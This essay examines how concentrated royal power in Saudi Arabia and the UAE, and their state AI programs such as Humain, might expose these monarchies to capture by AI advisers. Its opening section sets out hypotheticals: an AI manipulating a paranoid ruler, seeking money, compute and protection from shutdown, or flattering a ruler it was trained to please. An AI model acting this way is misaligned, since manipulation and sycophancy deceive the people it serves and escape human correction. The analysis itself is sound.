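# Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates: concentrated royal rule, state AI programs and exposure to capture by AI

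## Why might an AI system seek influence over a single ruler?

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are oil-rich monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. In each, a few members of the ruling families hold most political authority and also direct a large national artificial intelligence (AI) program. Generals, wives and chamberlains have often steered the monarchs they served, and an AI system that advises a ruler could in principle do the same. Nobody has found a case of this, in the Gulf or elsewhere, so the concern rests on history, experiments with AI models and a good deal of argument.

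A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the example of Facebook's recommendation algorithm in Myanmar. In 2016 and 2017 it spread hatred of the Rohingya minority because the company had set it to keep people on the site, and outrage kept them there. Facebook's researchers estimated that the algorithm had auto-played 53 percent of the videos that people in Myanmar watched. The algorithm was misaligned without being malicious, since it had no plan for the country.

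A ruler is *captured* when their decisions regularly serve an adviser's aims, whether or not the ruler notices. Winning one argument does not amount to capture. Suppose a chamberlain chooses which letters reach the king, and the king therefore keeps dismissing the chamberlain's rivals. The king is captured even if he thinks every dismissal was his own idea.

Under *personalist rule*, one leader decides policy and appointments, and no group can reliably restrain or remove that leader, as in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. *Exposure* is how easily an AI could influence a state's rulers, combined with how much it would gain by doing so. A small, poor island would have low exposure even if its president followed a chatbot's advice on everything, because the AI would gain little from that influence. A state can be exposed whether or not an AI has ever tried to exploit it.

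### Harari's argument

Harari's *Nexus* (2024) retells history as a history of how information flows, and his argument about rulers also starts from how information moves through a state. He gave a full version of the argument in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels from the months before the November 2024 US election. He describes a dictatorship as a centralized network in which reports flow to one hub and orders flow out of it. A democracy, in his account, spreads decisions among companies, associations, local governments and private people, and much of the information they use never passes through the capital. It also has ways to correct the center when the center is wrong, including elections, courts and a free press.

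Centralized decision-making lost out in the twentieth century. Soviet planners could not process all the information they received, made bad decisions, and had no way to discover their mistakes. Harari takes seriously the hypothesis that AI reverses this result, because large amounts of data overwhelm human planners but improve AI systems. He doubts that the reversal would last, because AI systems also make mistakes, and a state that has removed its means of correcting them will eventually make a terrible one.

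Harari also argues that AI threatens dictators themselves. He told Gardels that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but that army commanders, provincial governors, wives and cousins murdered, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. When one person holds all the power, "whoever controls that person controls the empire". He thinks such people are easy to control because they tend to be paranoid, and every sultanate and every Chinese dynasty had concubines, eunuchs and counselors who knew how to exploit that paranoia. A dictator who adopts AI gains a subordinate more capable than any of these. Harari said it would be "like stealing candy from a baby" for an AI to learn to manipulate Vladimir Putin or Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

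Harari argues in the Spotmedia interview that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and campaigning organizations. In an authoritarian system, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". He thinks dictatorships are far more vulnerable to this kind of takeover from the top, though he also expects democracies to suffer when bots fill the public conversation on which they depend.

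The case of the Roman emperor Tiberius shows how capture can work. Tacitus writes that Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard, encouraged Tiberius to leave Rome partly so that he could control the emperor's letters, which his soldiers carried. Tiberius left in 26 CE, settled on Capri and never entered the city again. For the next five years Sejanus controlled much of what the emperor learned about Rome, which gave him influence without having to out-argue Tiberius on each question of policy. An AI system that summarizes a ruler's reports every morning would be in much the same position.

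### What an AI would gain

This explains why a ruler might be easy to steer, but not why an AI system would do the steering, and Harari says less about that. He insists that AI is an agent and not a tool. A knife cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone, he told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, whereas an AI system makes decisions and invents things. In Astrid's *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*, the transcript of a conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, he adds that AIs will develop their own goals as they grow smarter than people, and that in the end they will probably be loyal to no government. He may be right, but he offers these as predictions and gives no reason why the goals would involve rulers.

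The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system pursuing almost any large aim would have a use for money, computing power and some protection against being shut down. A ruler who can grant these is an attractive target because the AI would have to persuade very few people to gain a lot. In a democracy, an AI that wanted a data center built would have to persuade investors, a power company, a planning board and perhaps a judge. Where one man controls the land, the power company and the investment fund, it would need only his approval.

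Capture could also happen without any such strategy. Suppose the makers of an *AI adviser* (a system that analyzes options and makes recommendations to a ruler, minister or board) trained it on its users' approval. It could learn that a particular ruler approves when it agrees with him. It would then tell him that his favorite project was sound, and he would consult it more and his skeptical ministers less. After a year or two, his decisions would regularly serve the system's narrow aim of pleasing him. The mechanism is the same as in the Facebook case, but with a single user. This scenario deserves at least as much attention as Bostrom's because it requires much less of the AI.

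### What has to be true of the state

Harari's argument is persuasive as a story, and stories about emperors are easy to find. Whether it applies to a particular government depends on which of its premises hold there.

The claim that people cannot control something more intelligent than themselves can be set aside here, because it is about AI systems and would be as true or false in Riyadh as in Washington. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), Harari says that neither history nor evolution offers an example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. But he had told Gardels something close to a counterexample, that in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union, experts in nuclear physics took orders from experts in theology or ideology. Many sultans must also have outlived viziers more intelligent than they were. These examples do not refute Harari, since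 the gap between people and future AI may be far wider than the gaps among humans, but they do suggest that intelligence alone does not bring command. Trust, access and armed guards also matter a lot, and they vary from one state to the next.

The comparison with Washington holds only if the autocrat rules alone, and Harari's Roman evidence casts doubt on that. If subordinates overthrew emperors by the dozen, the people around the throne had power of their own, and an AI that had won over an emperor might soon have lost its influence when he fell. In a *dynastic monarchy*, the ruling family as a group holds the main offices and can limit or replace the monarch. An AI that had captured the king would still have to deal with relatives who have known him all his life and have their own positions to protect. The first question about a state is therefore whether authority is concentrated. The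 evidence is who appoints the ministers and commanders, who can refuse an order and keep his post, and when anyone last removed a ruler.

However lonely a ruler is, an AI can influence him only if he or his staff consult it, but there are reasons to expect that autocrats will use it. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) writes that dictators promote loyal mediocrities because capable subordinates are best placed to mount a coup, and then govern badly as a result. He and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to offer two solutions. It can watch officials, for example by flagging a change in someone's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have interests of their own. Or it can replace the officials. Either way, the ruler puts an AI system between himself and his government, which is roughly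 the position Sejanus held.

An AI system with access to a ruler would still have to persuade him. Harari told Klein that intimacy is the strongest means of changing someone's mind, and that a close friend who drops small hints over many months can shift opinions that an article may leave unchanged. That is plausible for rulers, who have few people to confide in. His point about paranoia seems to me to fit the rest of the theory too neatly, since a ruler who suspects everyone may well suspect the AI and the foreign company that made it. How far AI systems can persuade people is a question for experiments. Contracts, official announcements and the duties a government assigns to its AI systems give some evidence of whether AI is close to the people who make decisions in a state.

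The value of influence over a ruler also depends on what he controls. "Controls the empire" covers governments with very different resources. A sanctioned government with little cash and few advanced chips could offer an AI system protection and not much else, while one with a large investment fund, spare electricity and data centers full of processors could offer nearly everything on Bostrom's list. "Control" needs a strict reading, because a ruler who must ask a foreign government before he buys chips, or a foreign company before he alters its model, does not fully control the chips or the model, and neither would an adviser who captured him.

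The last premise is that nobody would correct the problem. In an interview with *The Economist*, summarized in Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Harari* (2026), Harari describes a future in which finance is so complicated that only AI systems can follow it. In a crisis, a government takes a step because the AI recommended it, without knowing why. Officials who cannot follow the AI's reasoning cannot see when it is wrong. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of *Nexus*, describes a harsher case from the book, in which a regime builds a system of total surveillance against its subjects and the system grows powerful enough to act against the autocrat himself.

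Noticing errors and reversing them are separate abilities, and a state may have only one of them. Tiberius had both. According to the historian Josephus, his sister-in-law Antonia wrote to him about Sejanus's plotting and had a trusted slave carry the letter to Capri, outside the channel that Sejanus controlled. Tiberius still had the authority to act on it, and Sejanus was dead before the end of 31 CE. An autocracy can therefore recover from capture if the ruler still has one independent source of information. Formal institutions are a poor guide to whether he does. Harari notes that dictators seldom abolish elections and prefer to keep them as a facade, and a council or an audit office can be a facade too. Whether a ruler can reverse an error also depends on what he has given away. He can dismiss a minister he appointed on bad advice, but he cannot recall a copy of an AI model once it has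 left the country.

An AI could gain influence more easily where authority is concentrated, AI is close to the rulers and correction is weak. How much it would gain from that influence depends partly on the value of what the rulers control. Exposure is more like the product of ease and gain than their sum, so it stays low if either is very low.

### Why these two monarchies

Saudi Arabia has about 35 million inhabitants and an economy of more than a trillion dollars a year. It is an absolute monarchy under King Salman, whose son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, is prime minister, runs the government and chairs the Public Investment Fund, the country's main *sovereign wealth fund* (a state-owned investment fund). The UAE has about 11 million inhabitants, roughly nine in ten of them foreigners, and is considerably richer per head. It is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary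 ruler. Mohamed bin Zayed, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, is president, and Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, is vice-president and prime minister. The president's brother Tahnoon bin Zayed is national security adviser and chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. The two states are useful to compare because they share much that could affect their exposure to capture by AI, including oil wealth, weak elected institutions, ambitious AI programs and a reliance on American chips, but differ in how many people share power at the top. Their rulers are also a better test of Harari's argument than Putin or Maduro, because they have both the money and the wish to bring the most capable AI systems into government.

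## How much power rests with a few royals in Saudi Arabia and the UAE?

Saudi kings have always had nearly absolute legal power, but from 1975 to 2015 they could do little of importance without the agreement of about a dozen relatives. Legal powers are therefore a poor guide to who holds power in a Gulf monarchy. Better tests are who commands the soldiers and whether relatives could still remove the ruler. By those tests, one man now rules Saudi Arabia. The UAE is harder to judge because the president's brothers run much of the state and have never publicly fallen out with him.

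### Family rule and one-man rule

*All in the Family* (1999), by the American political scientist Michael Herb, is the standard account of Gulf monarchy. It explains why some Middle Eastern kings lost their thrones in the twentieth century and others kept them. The kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya governed through politicians and officers from outside their families, and army officers overthrew all three monarchies. In Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the emirates of the UAE, the ruling families took the main ministries themselves. Because cousins ran the police, the army and the foreign ministry, outsiders had no good position from which to plot. Herb called these states dynastic monarchies.

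*All the Kings' Sons*, Kristin Smith Diwan's 2021 analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, retells Herb's argument that Gulf rulers once treated their relatives as deadly rivals. They began to treat them as allies only when the modern state gave rulers jobs to hand out. A ruler could then console a disappointed brother with a ministry. This gave the brother a reason to defend the arrangement, but also staff, a budget and sometimes soldiers, which he could turn against a ruler who broke it.

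Gulf ruling families removed their rulers fairly often. Two of Qatar's four emirs between independence in 1971 and 2017 were overthrown, and a sultan of Oman overthrew his father (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). The Saudi family deposed King Saud in 1964. Two years later, the ruling family of Abu Dhabi, with British help, replaced its ruler Shakhbut with his brother Zayed, the father of the UAE's current president. The monarchies survived these removals, and the threat of removal was one reason rulers consulted their relatives.

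Herb draws on two more general books about dictatorship to judge when such a monarchy has become personalist. One, Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and finds that insiders removed 205 of them. A dictator's allies can therefore punish him, but their only reliable means is rebellion, which may get them killed. A dictator who wants more power can take it in steps too small or too ambiguous to justify that risk. Each step weakens the allies, until their threat to rebel is no longer credible and he can do much as he likes.

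The other book, *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, describes a continuing bargain between a dictator and his inner circle. A united circle can hold out for its share of power, but if it has factions, the dictator can deal with them separately and play them off against each other.

Herb's test is therefore whether the ruling family can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler. If it can, the monarchy is dynastic, however great the king's legal powers are; if it cannot, the monarchy is personalist, even if princes fill half the cabinet. A credible threat rarely has to be carried out, so a long, quiet reign looks the same from outside whether or not relatives restrain the ruler. The best evidence comes from occasions when a ruler badly hurt powerful relatives and they had to decide how to respond. Saudi Arabia has had several such occasions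 since 2015, and the UAE hardly any.

Published measures of personalism are of limited use here. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* condenses dozens of features of dictatorships into three scales, for party dominance, military rule and personalism. The scales vary over time, so they can show a ruler gathering power while the regime stays formally the same. But the data end in 2010, before Mohammed bin Salman held any important office, and several of the items behind the personalism scale concern a ruling party, which neither monarchy has. Simpler datasets sort regimes into types. *Letting Agrabah go*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, criticizes leading ones for labeling all six Gulf states "monarchies" without distinguishing further among them. The label doesn't separate a king who needs his brothers' consent from one who has imprisoned them.

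The V-Dem project, which scores the world's governments from the judgments of country experts, has an index that seems more relevant. Our World in Data reproduces its definition as power concentrated in one individual who delegates only the most trivial decisions. In practice the index measures how far other institutions constrain the head of government, so it doesn't count a brother who commands a tank brigade. Neither monarchy has a parliament or a court that can stop its ruler. One would therefore expect both to score high, but those scores wouldn't answer Herb's question.

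Political scientist Xavier Márquez's *An index of personal power* combines three kinds of evidence: constraints on the executive, how long one person has dominated the regime, and scholars' overall judgments. The second is misleading for Saudi Arabia, because the crown prince governs rather than the king. For both countries, the history of who did what to whom is more informative than any of the scores.

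### Saudi Arabia: from a dozen princes to one

Saudi Arabia's founder, Ibn Saud, fathered more than 40 sons, and after his death in 1953 the crown passed from one of them to the next. *A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg 2026), a study for the Berlin research institute SWP, describes Faisal, who died in 1975, as the last strong king of the old kind. After him, an informal group of a dozen or more princes, who held the most important ministries, made the big decisions by consensus. An AI that had won over King Fahd in 1990 would still have had to contend with his half-brother Abdullah, who commanded the National Guard, and his full brother Sultan, who ran the defense ministry.

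This arrangement restrained kings, but it also slowed the government, increasingly so as the princes aged. Abdullah was about 80 when he became king in 2005. Many decisions could not be made without him, and as his health declined, the kingdom often seemed paralyzed. Two crown princes died in 2011 and 2012, at 83 and 79. When Salman became king in January 2015, aged 79, many foreign partners thought the Saudi government was incapable of decisive policy.

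Within days Salman made his son Mohammed, then 29, minister of defense, head of the Royal Court and chairman of a new Council of Economic and Development Affairs. The council was formally a subcommittee of the cabinet, but Steinberg writes that it had more power than the economic ministries, which it coordinated and controlled. By the spring Mohammed had also taken control of the state oil company Aramco and the Public Investment Fund, and had put loyal followers in charge of both.

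A second new council, for political and security affairs, oversaw the ministries responsible for the police, the army and intelligence. Mohammed bin Salman's older cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, the interior minister, dominated internal security at the time. In April 2015 Salman dismissed his first crown prince, his half-brother Muqrin, and promoted bin Nayef in his place, with his own son next in line. For two years the two cousins divided the government between them, while Saudis assumed the younger one would win and discussed when it would happen.

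Mohammed bin Salman replaced bin Nayef as crown prince in June 2017. Saudi Arabia and three allies had just blockaded Qatar, and bin Nayef is said to have opposed the blockade and opened a secret channel to the Qatari emir. The king summoned bin Nayef to the palace in Mecca, where a follower of Mohammed bin Salman demanded his resignation and, according to reports that Steinberg relies on, held him overnight without his medication for diabetes and high blood pressure. In the morning bin Nayef agreed to resign and had to swear allegiance to his cousin on camera. Mohammed bin Salman took over the security council the same month. The government then moved the special forces and the domestic intelligence service from the interior ministry to a new agency, the Presidency for State Security, which answers to the Royal Court.

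The National Guard, which earlier kings had kept separate from the regular army, was the one armed force still outside Mohammed bin Salman's control. Its commander, Mitab bin Abdullah, a son of the late king, lost his post to a loyalist in November 2017. The crown prince then had about a dozen princes and some 200 businessmen, officials and officers detained at the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, in what Saudi media described as a campaign against corruption. The detainees had to hand over money and property before they could leave. Witnesses spoke of torture, and one man died there. Mohammed bin Salman put the proceeds at about $100 billion. It mattered more in the long run that the defense and interior ministries and the National Guard now all answered to him.

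In a last round of arrests in March 2020, the authorities detained bin Nayef again, along with Ahmad bin Abdulaziz, the king's younger full brother. Some relatives had reportedly preferred Ahmad as crown prince. The government is said to have accused both men of plotting a coup, though other sources described only rude remarks within the family. Neither had reappeared by the time Steinberg wrote.

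By Herb's test, the result is very clear. Between 2015 and 2020, leading branches of the family lost their place in the succession, control of the interior ministry and the National Guard, and a great deal of money. Some of their members were detained, and there is no record of organized resistance. Steinberg concludes that since November 2017 the king and his son have not had to fear a coup by a rival prince with his own power base. The arrests of 2020 suggest that the crown prince may have been less sure of this.

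### How the king's court made it possible

King Saud had tried something similar. Around 1960 he gave several of his young sons senior posts, some of them military, and his brothers deposed him in 1964, partly because of these appointments. Why did Salman succeed where Saud failed?

Herb's explanation is the Royal Court, which prepares the king's decrees and controls access to him. Throughout the decades of consensus, a Saudi king could legally appoint or dismiss anyone by decree, but custom and fear of his relatives' reaction restrained him. As head of the court, Salman's son Mohammed could use his father's legal authority to pursue his own ambitions. A prince who resisted him was defying the king, which was much more serious than quarreling with a young cousin.

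The victims also lost power one at a time, much as Svolik and Geddes and her colleagues would predict. Ibn Saud's sons had different mothers, and the strongest faction among them was the Sudairi Seven, a group of full brothers. Muqrin was not one of them, so his dismissal in 2015 brought the throne closer to the Sudairi branch and gave bin Nayef, a son of one of the seven, a promotion. When bin Nayef was dismissed in turn, Muqrin was no longer in a position to help him. Many of the other brothers who might have led an opposition were dead or frail. The clergy's loss of influence also helped. In 1964 senior religious scholars had issued a ruling that made Saud's removal respectable. Since 2017 the crown prince has curbed the influence of the official clergy and imprisoned popular preachers outside it, including Salman al-Auda, who had 14 million followers on Twitter.

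According to many reports, King Salman has had at least one stroke and been diagnosed with dementia. Steinberg thinks he probably let his son act freely on purpose, so calling the king captured would be a stretch. Still, the episode shows how much power a position beside an aging ruler can give someone with little standing of his own. In January 2015, Mohammed bin Salman had no significant following in the family, but he had his father's trust and ran the office that controlled his father's decrees.

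### The men around the crown prince

The crown prince chose men with no power of their own to enforce his rule. Until 2018 his closest confidant appears to have been Saud al-Qahtani, who before 2015 had been a minor court employee responsible for monitoring the media. Qahtani rose to the rank of minister. His staff ran networks of automated Twitter accounts to praise the crown prince, expanded electronic surveillance inside the kingdom and used spyware against critics abroad. The other enforcer was Turki al-Sheikh, a former bodyguard. According to Steinberg, al-Sheikh detained bin Nayef in Mecca, and he and his men also ran the detentions at the Ritz-Carlton.

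In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Steinberg considers Qahtani's responsibility established, and notes that, according to US intelligence, the crown prince himself gave the order to capture or kill Khashoggi. Qahtani lost his titles but escaped prosecution, and it is unclear whether he ever stopped advising. Turki al-Sheikh moved into sports and entertainment.

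The men who then rose to prominence were known mainly as economic advisers. They include Mohammed Al al-Sheikh, a minister of state who is probably more influential than his titles suggest, the finance minister Mohammed al-Jadaan, the former economy minister Mohammed al-Tuwaijri and the tourism minister Ahmad al-Khateeb. All four sit on the board of the Public Investment Fund, which a fifth member of the group, Yasir al-Rumayyan, runs. They are more competent and less alarming than the enforcers. But according to Steinberg, everyone in the ruler's circle, enforcers and advisers alike, depended completely on his favor. People in that position have reason to hesitate before telling him that a project will fail.

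The economist Issam al-Zamil was arrested in September 2017 after criticizing the plan to sell shares in Aramco, and he was later sentenced to 15 years in prison. A ruler who imprisons people for questioning a share sale will hear fewer doubts about the next one, and he may be late to find out if his remaining advisers are wrong.

The crown prince's working habits concentrate power further. He is known for working late into the night, and numerous reports describe a tendency to micromanage. Because more decisions pass through him, an adviser, human or artificial, has more to gain by influencing him. But a man who checks details may also be harder to fool than a king who signs whatever the court puts in front of him.

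Princes still hold senior government posts. The crown prince's younger brother Khalid is defense minister, and the foreign minister, Faisal bin Farhan, belongs to a more distant branch of the family. Arab News' *King Salman issues royal decrees* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the king made Abdulaziz bin Salman, an older half-brother of the crown prince and already energy minister, minister of industry and mineral resources as well. A month later he also received the government's procurement authority, according to The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). In 1990, however, senior princes ran ministries they held for decades more or less as their own property, and the king could not easily take them back. Today a royal minister serves at the pleasure of the king and the crown prince, as a commoner does. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes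 Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026) reports that when the cabinet's four-year term ended in August 2026, a single royal decree renewed it with every minister in place.

Observers mostly agree about the facts of these events but disagree about their merits. Steinberg says the removal of bin Nayef and Mitab amounted to a coup d'état. In *The Saudi Succession and the Sociocultural-Religious Reforms of Mohammed bin Salman*, an essay sympathetic to the crown prince, Ali Shihabi calls the same events a bloodless succession from one royal generation to the next and half of a double revolution. The historian Bernard Haykel (2017), in *Saudi Arabia's Game of Thrones*, written just after bin Nayef was removed, saw a break with decades of consensus and a return to the absolute monarchy of Ibn Saud. His comparison suggests that the consensus of 1975 to 2015 was the exception in Saudi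 history. It depended on a generation of strong brothers who balanced one another, and there is no similar generation to replace them.

### The UAE: seven emirates and one family

The UAE was formed in 1971, when Britain withdrew from the Gulf and the rulers of several small sheikhdoms agreed to federate. The rulers of the seven emirates form the Federal Supreme Council, which elects the president and ratifies federal laws. The constitution requires five of the seven votes, including both Abu Dhabi's and Dubai's, for substantive decisions. It also leaves each emirate in control of its own oil and gas.

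That last provision has mattered most, because Abu Dhabi has almost nine tenths of the country's land and around 95 percent of its oil. Abu Dhabi's ruler has always been the federal president and a member of Dubai's ruling family has always been prime minister, though this is custom, not law. Dubai kept much of its independence for a long time, resisting plans for a closer union in the 1970s and keeping a separate military force until the late 1990s. But in late 2009 it could not pay its debts, and Abu Dhabi's government and two Abu Dhabi banks provided about 10 billion dollars in support. When Dubai opened the world's tallest building in January 2010, it changed the planned name from Burj Dubai to Burj Khalifa, after Abu Dhabi's ruler.

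In Arabic names "bin" means "son of", so each "bin Zayed" here is a son of Zayed, the UAE's founding president. Khalifa bin Zayed had a stroke in 2014, and his half-brother Mohamed bin Zayed governed in practice until he succeeded him as president in 2022. Mohamed is the eldest of six full brothers among Zayed's nineteen or so sons, and the six have worked as a bloc for decades. Tahnoon bin Zayed is national security adviser and one of two deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi. Abdullah bin Zayed has been foreign minister since 2006. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed and Sheikh Mansour meet to discuss UAE's national development priorities* (2026) lists Mansour bin Zayed as vice-president, deputy prime minister and chief of the presidential court. Business reaches the president through that court. In Riyadh, the king's son used the equivalent post to break the power of his relatives.

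Khaled bin Mohamed, the president's eldest son, is the newest member of the group. He joined Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the emirate's main governing body, in 2019. Over the next year and a half he joined the boards that oversee the emirate's economy and its oil company, Adnoc. He became crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2023. He now chairs the Executive Council, according to Emirates 24|7's *Khalid bin Mohammed meets Hamdan bin Mohammed at UAE Government Annual Meetings* (2026), and the executive committee of Adnoc's board, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled urges Adnoc to further strengthen role* (2026). So the heir already leads the day-to-day government of the richest emirate and much of the supervision of its oil.

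All of these men except Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, belong to Abu Dhabi's ruling family and owe their positions to it. As prime minister he chairs the federal cabinet, and he has considerable freedom in administration, business and the government's public image. Abu Dhabi mostly controls defense, intelligence and foreign policy, although his son Hamdan, Dubai's crown prince, has held the title of defense minister since 2024.

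There is a case that Mohamed bin Zayed rules alone rather than as one of a small group. He commands the armed forces, which he spent years building up, and has the last word on everything of strategic importance. No brother is known to have won an argument with him, and he decides who holds every important post in Abu Dhabi. His full brothers may simply be his senior staff.

But the appointments of March 2023 suggest that Mohamed could not safely ignore his brothers. On the day he passed them over to make his son crown prince, he made Mansour vice-president and named Tahnoon and another brother, Hazza, deputy rulers. These posts look very much like the consolation prizes in Diwan's retelling of Herb. Mohamed bin Salman's cousins, by contrast, were put under house arrest. The brothers have also long run their own fields of work, with their own staff and contacts abroad. If the president began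 to make strange decisions, several people with resources would notice, and they could talk to one another without his permission.

The UAE's leadership is most reasonably described as a small family group with a dominant head. The group is much smaller than the old Saudi one and has never shown that it could remove him, so it is closer to personalist rule than Herb's classic cases were. More people are placed to notice a problem than in the Saudi system, but there are also more people through whom an AI could gain influence. An AI adviser that influenced the man in charge of the president's papers or intelligence might not need to influence the president directly.

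### Are they sultans?

The best-known argument that both countries now have a new kind of rule comes from Christopher Davidson's *From Sheikhs to Sultanism* (2021). Davidson argues that Mohammed bin Salman and Mohamed bin Zayed have replaced their predecessors' rule by consensus with a "more autocratic, more personalistic" system. He calls it "sultanism", the German sociologist Max Weber's term for traditional rule in which the administration and the army have become the ruler's personal instruments. Davidson surveyed residents of both countries and interviewed Saudis and Emiratis who had worked for their governments, as well as a further 53 businesspeople, academics and activists. He then compared how the two men came to power and how they govern with the record of earlier rulers. He allows that this sultanism may still be only emerging.

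Albadr Alshateri disputes Davidson's argument in a review that shares the book's title, *From Sheikhs to Sultanism*. He first argues that the concept of sultanism is unclear, because traditional rulers always had wide discretion and nobody can say where tradition ends and sultanism begins. He then argues that modern states have grown too complex for one person to control. Rulers depend on what the Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca called the second stratum, a larger group of officials and notables, to get anything done. In his view, power spreads as the bureaucracy grows, and a ruler who strayed too far from custom would provoke rivals within his family to remove him. Alshateri sees ordinary dynastic politics rather than structural change in Davidson's stories of rivalry and promotion. He is a former professor at the UAE's National Defense College in Abu Dhabi, which is relevant when weighing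 his argument but does not refute it.

The Saudi case counts against Alshateri's argument about rivals, because the crown prince departed from custom about as far as anyone could and the relatives who objected lost. Alshateri's point about bureaucracy is stronger. No crown prince can read every contract, and Steinberg describes a Saudi administration so slow that its ruler rages at his ministers. But being able to delay an order doesn't mean officials can refuse it, and the crown prince has responded to delays by putting loyal followers in the key positions. Alshateri also notes that the private sector produces over half of Saudi output and employs more than 5 million of the UAE's 7.2 million workers. This is weak evidence that royal power is limited, since most of those workers are foreigners whose right to stay depends on the state, and the people detained at the Ritz-Carlton included some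 of the richest businessmen in the Arab world.

Alshateri's criticism of Davidson is stronger on the UAE. He points out that even in Davidson's account, Mohamed bin Zayed rose to power in a fairly traditional way, whereas Mohammed bin Salman's rise was momentous. Mohamed bin Zayed waited his turn, succeeded a half-brother and kept his full brothers in office. If sultanism means that the ruler has broken his family's power, the evidence for it comes overwhelmingly from Saudi Arabia.

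Other readers sided with Davidson. The *British Journal of Middle Eastern Studies* called the book far and away the best work on the two leaders, in a passage the publisher quotes. *Intertwining Power-Politics and Resonating Threat Perceptions* (2023), a Japanese review essay, treats it as a study of recent structural changes in the Gulf. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The think tank International IDEA reports a rise of "personalized authoritarianism" in the region and names Saudi Arabia among the cases, but it defines the term as power in the hands of a small group of elites. The UAE easily meets that definition, and so would the Saudi Arabia of 1990. Herb's narrower test is more useful here, because a dozen princes who could remove a king could also have overruled his adviser.

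### What can still be blocked, and who comes next

In the UAE, Dubai has the clearest formal veto, since the Supreme Council cannot decide a substantive matter without its vote. But the oil, the largest investment funds and most of the big state companies belong to Abu Dhabi rather than the federation, so Dubai's ruler has no vote on how they are run. Even on federal questions, it is hard to find an important recent decision that he blocked. Dubai's main protection is probably that Abu Dhabi has little to gain from a public quarrel with the country's commercial center.

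Nobody in Abu Dhabi has a formal veto over the ruler, but his brothers have an informal one if they act together. The succession may test it. Mohamed bin Zayed is 65 and his son is 44, so uncles with decades of experience may have to take orders from a nephew. Diwan expects the shift from brothers to sons across the Gulf to make successions more certain in the long run, but to strain some families on the way. The shift also narrows the ruling group, because each time power passes to a son, the new ruler's uncles and cousins are one step further from the throne. Rulers may stop consulting them once the men who grew up with that habit are gone.

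In Saudi Arabia, only King Salman has an undoubted right to stop his son Mohammed bin Salman. The king, who turns 91 at the end of December 2026, has already dismissed two crown princes. Reuters reported in 2018 that he had called off the first planned sale of Aramco shares. He is also said to have stepped in after Khashoggi's murder, but Steinberg finds the evidence for such interventions thin.

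The family has one formal body, the Allegiance Council, which King Abdullah created in 2006 so that senior princes could approve the choice of an heir. In June 2017, 31 of its 34 members reportedly approved Mohammed bin Salman, but his cousin was under guard at the time, so the vote is little evidence of what they thought. King Salman made a more substantial concession that month to calm the relatives, accepting a rule that Mohammed bin Salman may not name one of his own sons as heir. Diwan doubts that the rule will bind him once he is king, because Salman and Abdullah both rearranged the succession to suit themselves.

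Mohammed bin Salman is 41 and could govern for another half century if he lives as long as his father. Anyone who gained his confidence early could keep it for decades. There is no deputy crown prince, so if he died tomorrow, the choice of a new heir would fall to an ailing king and a family that has not had to agree on anything difficult since 2015.

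## What is Saudi Arabia building, and who directs it?

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, on May 12, 2025, the day before President Trump landed in Riyadh. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), whose board he chairs, owned all of Humain, and he became the company's chairman as well. No relative, minister or court can stop him from building whatever he likes, but most of what Humain has promised does not exist yet.

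### The company

According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), Humain would run and invest in every stage of the AI business. Its most expensive plans are for data centers, which house and power AI chips. Engineers call the chips and data centers together *compute* and usually measure it by the electricity it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Humain wants to rent compute to other companies, in large blocks or through a cloud service that charges by use.

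Its best-known model is ALLaM, an Arabic language model that began at a government agency, the Saudi Data and AI Authority. Humain put ALLaM into a public chat app in August 2025. Two months later it presented Humain One, an operating system in which software agents carry out the user's instructions. *Agentic AI* like this carries out a chain of tasks by itself instead of answering one request at a time. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had already tried Humain One on its own payroll and personnel work.

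Humain also sells to organizations that don't want to build a data center. Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026) describes a ready-made computing system for oil companies, banks and manufacturers that are new to AI. The same month, Humain made its first investment in a Saudi company, MOZN. The two will work together on AI products for financial institutions and public bodies, according to Arab News' *Humain invests in Saudi AI firm MOZN to develop enterprise AI solutions* (2026).

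Amin's boldest recent promise, made in November, was that the world's largest open-weight model, with 3 trillion parameters, would be available in Saudi Arabia in December (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. "Available in Saudi Arabia" could mean that Humain trained the model or only that it will host one, which would be a very different achievement. Amin also said that Humain would own its whole system, built and operated in the kingdom, though the chips come from American companies.

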